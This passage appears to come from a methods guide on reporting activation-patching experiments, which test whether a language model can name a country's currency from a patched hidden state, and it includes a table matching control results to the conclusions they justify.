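To interpret a result, a reader needs to know both models and their versions, the two layers and how the researcher chose them, the exact template, the position of the slot, and the number of tokens generated. The reader also needs the number of facts before and after filtering, and the numbers of different subjects and different answers. The control scores should appear beside the main score and use the same scoring rule and number of attempts.

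The scoring rule should include any accepted alternative answers. Karvonen and colleagues listed alternatives for about ten of their answers, so that "USA" counted for "United States". A currency test would need to accept both "yuan" and "renminbi" for China.

It's also worth trying several wordings of the template. Li and colleagues tested four harmless rewordings of each question at a single pair of layers, and the average patching score fell by 1.4 percentage points. Scores at that setting averaged only about 12 per cent, so the drop was roughly an eighth of the successes.

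The conclusion should then go no further than the controls allow:

| Result | What the researcher can write |
|---|---|
| The unpatched template scores as well as the right state | "The template produces these answers without the subject's state." |
| The right state beats random vectors but not other countries' states | "A country's state leads the model to name a currency, but not reliably the right one." |
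| The right state beats other countries' states only when any target layer counts | "The state affects the answer, but we can't say at which layer the currency is extractable." |
| The right state beats other countries' states at a pair of layers chosen in advance | "This model can produce the currency from this state, with this template and these layers." |
| The right state fails, although plain text works | "This model did not extract the currency from this state under these settings." |
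| Only the source model has learned a new fact, and the old answer appears | "The answer does not reflect what the source model newly learned." |
| Only the source model has learned a new fact, and the new answer appears more often than with an unchanged source | "The state carried information about the currency that the source model had learned." |
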